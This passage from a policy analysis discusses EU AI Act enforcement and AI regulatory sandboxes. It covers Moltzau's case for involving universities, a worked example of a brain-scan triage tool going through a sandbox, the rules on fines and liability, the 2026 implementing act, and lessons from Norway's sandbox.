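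High-risk systems have received much less enforcement, mainly because late standards delayed the rules that cover them, not because staff were busy with general-purpose models. Those rules do not yet apply, so a Commission spokesman was overstating when he said in September that the Act was "fully enforced", a remark reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. National authorities will do most of the enforcing, and many were slow to prepare. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

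The AI Office could have more trouble dividing its attention among its tasks once the high-risk rules apply. It already supervises some AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains. If a model developer sells its own hiring tool, the Office could have to check the tool for discrimination while investigating whether the developer's newest model can break into other companies' computers. The investigation will usually seem more urgent, even though the hiring tool may already be rejecting applicants.

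## Regulatory sandboxes and the use of research in regulation

An AI regulatory sandbox lets a company that is unsure how the AI Act applies to a product work through the question with a regulator before selling the product. Moltzau worked on these sandboxes at the AI Office. His most specialised position concerns the role of academia in them. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, his 2024 article in *Harvard Data Science Review* is about the importance of working with academia within sandboxes.

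### Why he wants researchers involved

At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, a yearly United Nations meeting hosted that year by Norway, Moltzau explained why he wants researchers involved in regulation. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he said he was speaking for himself, not for the Commission. He argued that AI often demands deep specialist knowledge, so officials who ignore scientists will make worse policy, and that without research "we won't even know what the outcomes are". He admitted that five years of working with Norwegian researchers may have biased him.

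He described sandboxes as a source of this evidence. When a company leaves one, the authority writes an exit report. Moltzau hopes these reports will show whether products from small companies, for example in health, work well for citizens, and how companies can deal with overlapping laws. Researchers could help design the tests and compare the reports, but he did not say at the session what role universities should have in a sandbox or who should pay them.

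Some of his examples gave his argument only weak support. An official at the Norwegian tax administration asked how research could help agencies that swing between neglecting privacy and being too cautious. Moltzau described a friend who waited about three months for unemployment pay after her pregnancy benefit ended. When he called the agency, it told him that privacy rules kept it from sharing the data internally. His only evidence for this was the agency's explanation, and a slow computer system could have caused the same delay. He balanced the example with the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. He advised the tax administration to build its own competence and work with research centres.

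At the same session, Eltjo Poort of CGI, an IT services company, objected to rules based on the number of floating-point operations because the technology changes too quickly. Moltzau compared the Act's threshold to a speed limit, above which extra requirements may apply. The comparison makes clear that the threshold doesn't ban large models, but it doesn't address Poort's objection that the threshold would go out of date. The same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, while a crash at a given speed remains about as dangerous.

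### A hospital tool from application to exit report

Suppose a company with 20 employees has built software that reads head scans and moves those with a likely bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue. The software is a medical device and a high-risk AI system. The company does not know how much human oversight the Act requires for software that only changes the order of the queue. The steps below follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the published draft of the implementing act that Moltzau helped to write.

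The company applies together with the hospital where it wants to run the test. The draft allows joint applications with an organisation that will use the system or with another relevant third party, which could be a university. The software must not be on the market yet, unless the company is about to change it substantially. The authority considers:

- whether the company needs a sandbox to solve its problem
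- how much other companies and regulators could learn from the project
- its benefit to the public
- how mature and economically viable it is
- how innovative the system is

The authority has three months to answer, and the company can appeal a rejection. Small companies take part free of charge unless the project causes exceptional costs.

The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan that sets an end date, lists the legal requirements they will examine, and describes the safeguards and what happens after a serious incident. The data protection authority joins because the scans are personal data. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), Article 59 of the Act lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The company could therefore train its software on old scans the hospital made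 to treat patients. It may do this only for certain systems of substantial public interest, including tools for diagnosing disease, and only if anonymous or artificial data would not be good enough. It must delete the data afterwards.

At first the software runs in the background while radiologists work as usual. Suppose it processes 2,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed, and flags 92 of those. It catches 77 of the 80 bleeds on scans from new machines (96%), but only 15 of the 20 from older ones (75%). With only 20 cases, the true rate for older machines could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The company would need about 70 bleeds from older machines to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. A university statistician could have pointed this out while the plan was still a draft.

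The company may then test the software in real conditions, with radiologists seeing its results. The sandbox plan must include a plan for this test, and the ordinary rules on clinical studies still apply. The authority can suspend the project if the company does not follow the sandbox plan or if a serious risk to patients appears that cannot be reduced enough.

At the end, the company receives written proof of what it did and which requirements the authority examined. The exit report follows within two months and adds the legal questions, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents and the lessons for similar cases. Neither document is an approval, so the company still needs a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For a medical device like this one, a notified body (an organisation the state authorises to check products)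 carries out the assessment.

The draft makes exit reports less useful as evidence because it lets the authority publish a full report only if the company agrees, although the authority may publish non-confidential key findings. A company whose software missed a quarter of bleeds on older machines has good reason to refuse. If many such companies refuse, the published reports will make sandbox products look better than they are.

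### Fines and liability

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, an authority cannot fine a company for breaching the Act in the sandbox if the company keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the authority responsible for them actively supervised the system and gave guidance on how to comply.

| What the company does during the test | Can an authority fine it? |
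|---|---|
| Breaches the AI Act while following the plan and guidance in good faith | No |
| Breaches data protection law while following the guidance of the data protection authority that supervises the test | No |
| Breaches medical device law when no medical device authority took part | Yes |
| Breaches the AI Act after ignoring the plan | Yes |

The company remains liable for damage in all these cases, and taking part in a sandbox is not a defence. If the software wrongly moves a patient's scan down the queue and the delay causes brain damage, the patient can seek compensation under ordinary liability law.

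The protection from AI Act fines will help this company little at first. The high-risk duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028, so a project that ends before then cannot breach them. Protection from data protection fines will help more, because data protection law already applies in full.

Sandboxes in other fields can go further and suspend a legal requirement during a test. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, which allow such temporary exemptions (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The agreement follows a September proposal by the Commission that Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. It is a recommendation, so it does not change the AI Act.

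### The implementing act and the new deadline

The Commission adopted the implementing act on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). It had published the draft in December 2025 and accepted comments for four weeks. The act applies the same rules to every AI regulatory sandbox in the EU so that authorities in one country can recognise results from another.

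Each member state must have a sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the AI Act originally required. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the delay to the package of amendments that also postponed the high-risk rules. Member states had asked for a deadline of December 2027. Several countries can share a sandbox, and the AI Office may open one for the systems it supervises.

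The adopted text differs from the draft in some useful ways. It gives public bodies the same terms as small companies, so a public hospital that built its own software could normally take part for free. Larger companies pay no more than the actual cost. Authorities are expected to use the common templates, rather than just take them into account as in the draft, and to depart from them only where strictly necessary. Notified bodies are also to give favourable weight to exit reports, which should shorten the conformity assessment to "a reasonable extent".

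Under the act, authorities should help "research and experimentation labs" take part where appropriate, and the draft contained nearly the same words. This is compatible with Moltzau's position but leaves each authority to decide whether to involve universities. No clause can be traced to him, because several officials worked on the text and the Commission then revised it.

### Learning from outside Europe

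During his Cambridge fellowship, Moltzau asked how to build more inclusive sandboxes that learn from the "global majority", a term for the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America and others of non-European descent. He wanted solutions that benefit more citizens and do not repeat a history of exploitation through technology. At the Internet Governance Forum, he said that a practical reason to look beyond Europe is that digital payment owes more to Africa. He also contributed in a personal capacity to the Datasphere Initiative's global report on AI sandboxes (2025).

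*Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* argues that sandboxes should be judged mainly by how much they teach policymakers about a technology. By that standard, a project can succeed even if the company abandons its product, as long as the regulator learns why and tells others. A European authority could also learn from a Kenyan or Brazilian project without copying either country's law.

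The EU's rules do little to bring in that experience. The draft required companies without an office in the EU to pay a fee and appoint a representative who could be held liable. The adopted act gives priority to small companies with an office or branch in the EU. A Nairobi start-up with a good diagnostic tool for clinics that have few doctors would therefore be at a disadvantage, even though European regulators might learn more from it than from another Munich start-up.

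### What earlier sandboxes have shown

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for about a decade, beginning with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2016, but there is still little evidence that they achieve their goals. The available studies mostly measure how much money participating companies raise and how many patents they obtain, not whether customers were safer or regulators wrote better rules. The funding figures are also hard to interpret because regulators choose promising companies, which might have attracted investors anyway.

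A closer comparison is Norway, where the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, runs a sandbox for "responsible AI" in which it helps organisations apply privacy law. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) uses it as a case study to inform the design of AI sandboxes elsewhere in Europe. The paper examines how the authority handles its shift from a watchdog that checks organisations to a partner that helps them innovate.

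An official who has spent months helping a company improve a product may find it harder to order its withdrawal. Moltzau recognised this kind of conflict in his submission on Norway's digitalisation strategy, where he argued that one body could not both issue fines and act as a facilitator. In AI Act sandboxes, the authorities that enforce the law also help companies comply with it, but he did not address the conflict at the Internet Governance Forum. The German appliedAI Institute recommends that authorities separate market supervision from the units that support innovation. That would ease the problem in a large authority, but a small one may not have enough specialists for two teams.

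Two of Datatilsynet's projects show what such a sandbox can do. Akershus University Hospital brought a tool that predicts heart failure from heart recordings, and the participants examined whether it might work less well for some groups of patients. The welfare agency NAV wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. Its project found that NAV could probably use such a model legally, but that it was doubtful whether the law let it train one on people's records. Resolving that doubt required a clearer law rather than more research.

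In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025), a law scholar at Trinity College Dublin, examines what the new sandboxes will need, using the Act, research on financial sandboxes and public information about preparations in all 27 member states. Ahern identifies three main challenges: authorities need enough capacity, they must coordinate so that companies do not receive conflicting messages, and the sandboxes must be attractive enough for companies to join. Few of the sandboxes had opened at the time, so the study cannot show how often these problems will occur.

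The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raises similar concerns, warning that some authorities will have more resources than others and that companies may deliberately choose a less strict sandbox. The common rules adopted since then reduce this risk on paper, but two authorities can use the same template and still ask very different questions. More encouragingly, Spain started early, and its experience led to compliance guidelines in December 2025 that companies outside the sandbox can also use.

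### What universities could and could not fix

Universities could help authorities most by lending them experts. An authority that supervises a brain-scan tool one month and a hiring tool the next cannot employ an expert in every field, but it could borrow one from a university for a few weeks. The appliedAI Institute also recommends outside experts, partly because participating companies are then more likely to accept the results. But universities compete with AI companies for the same people, and a country with few AI researchers will not gain many by inviting them into a sandbox. An authority also needs its own lawyers and inspectors to make binding decisions, because it cannot hand those decisions over to a university.

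Researchers could help with coordination by comparing exit reports to find cases in which, for example, the Irish and Spanish authorities gave opposite advice on human oversight, though they could not make either authority change its advice. To compare the reports well, they would need access to unpublished ones, under a duty of confidentiality.

It is less clear that universities would make sandboxes more attractive. A small company without a statistician would gain from free help with its tests, but a larger one may worry about showing its product to academics who want to publish and may work with a competitor next year. The exit report does not assure either company that its product is legal, which is probably what both want most. Companies can instead hire a lawyer, which may be faster than waiting up to three months for a place.

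Universities are not automatically independent either. Many own shares in companies that their researchers founded, and many take money from industry. A laboratory that helped build the brain-scan software should not judge whether it works.

Researchers could be more useful by testing whether sandboxes work at all than by advising on single projects. If an authority had places for ten of twenty equally suitable applicants, it could choose by lottery. Researchers could then follow both groups for several years and compare how long each product took to reach the market and how many serious incidents it caused. The lottery would rule out the regulator's preference for promising companies as an explanation for any difference. Ten companies in each group would be enough to detect only a very large effect, so several countries would have to pool their results. The implementing act leaves room for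 this, since it asks the Commission and the AI Board to evaluate the sandboxes and allows an independent body to carry out the evaluation.

Jason Tucker, who studies AI and global health at Umeå University, warned at the Internet Governance Forum that health systems divert money from underfunded public care into AI in the hope of a "magic pill". A sandbox can establish whether the brain-scan software is safe and lawful, but its exit report need not cover whether the hospital would have helped more patients by hiring another radiologist. A university could study that question if asked, but the hospital would still have to decide how to spend its money.
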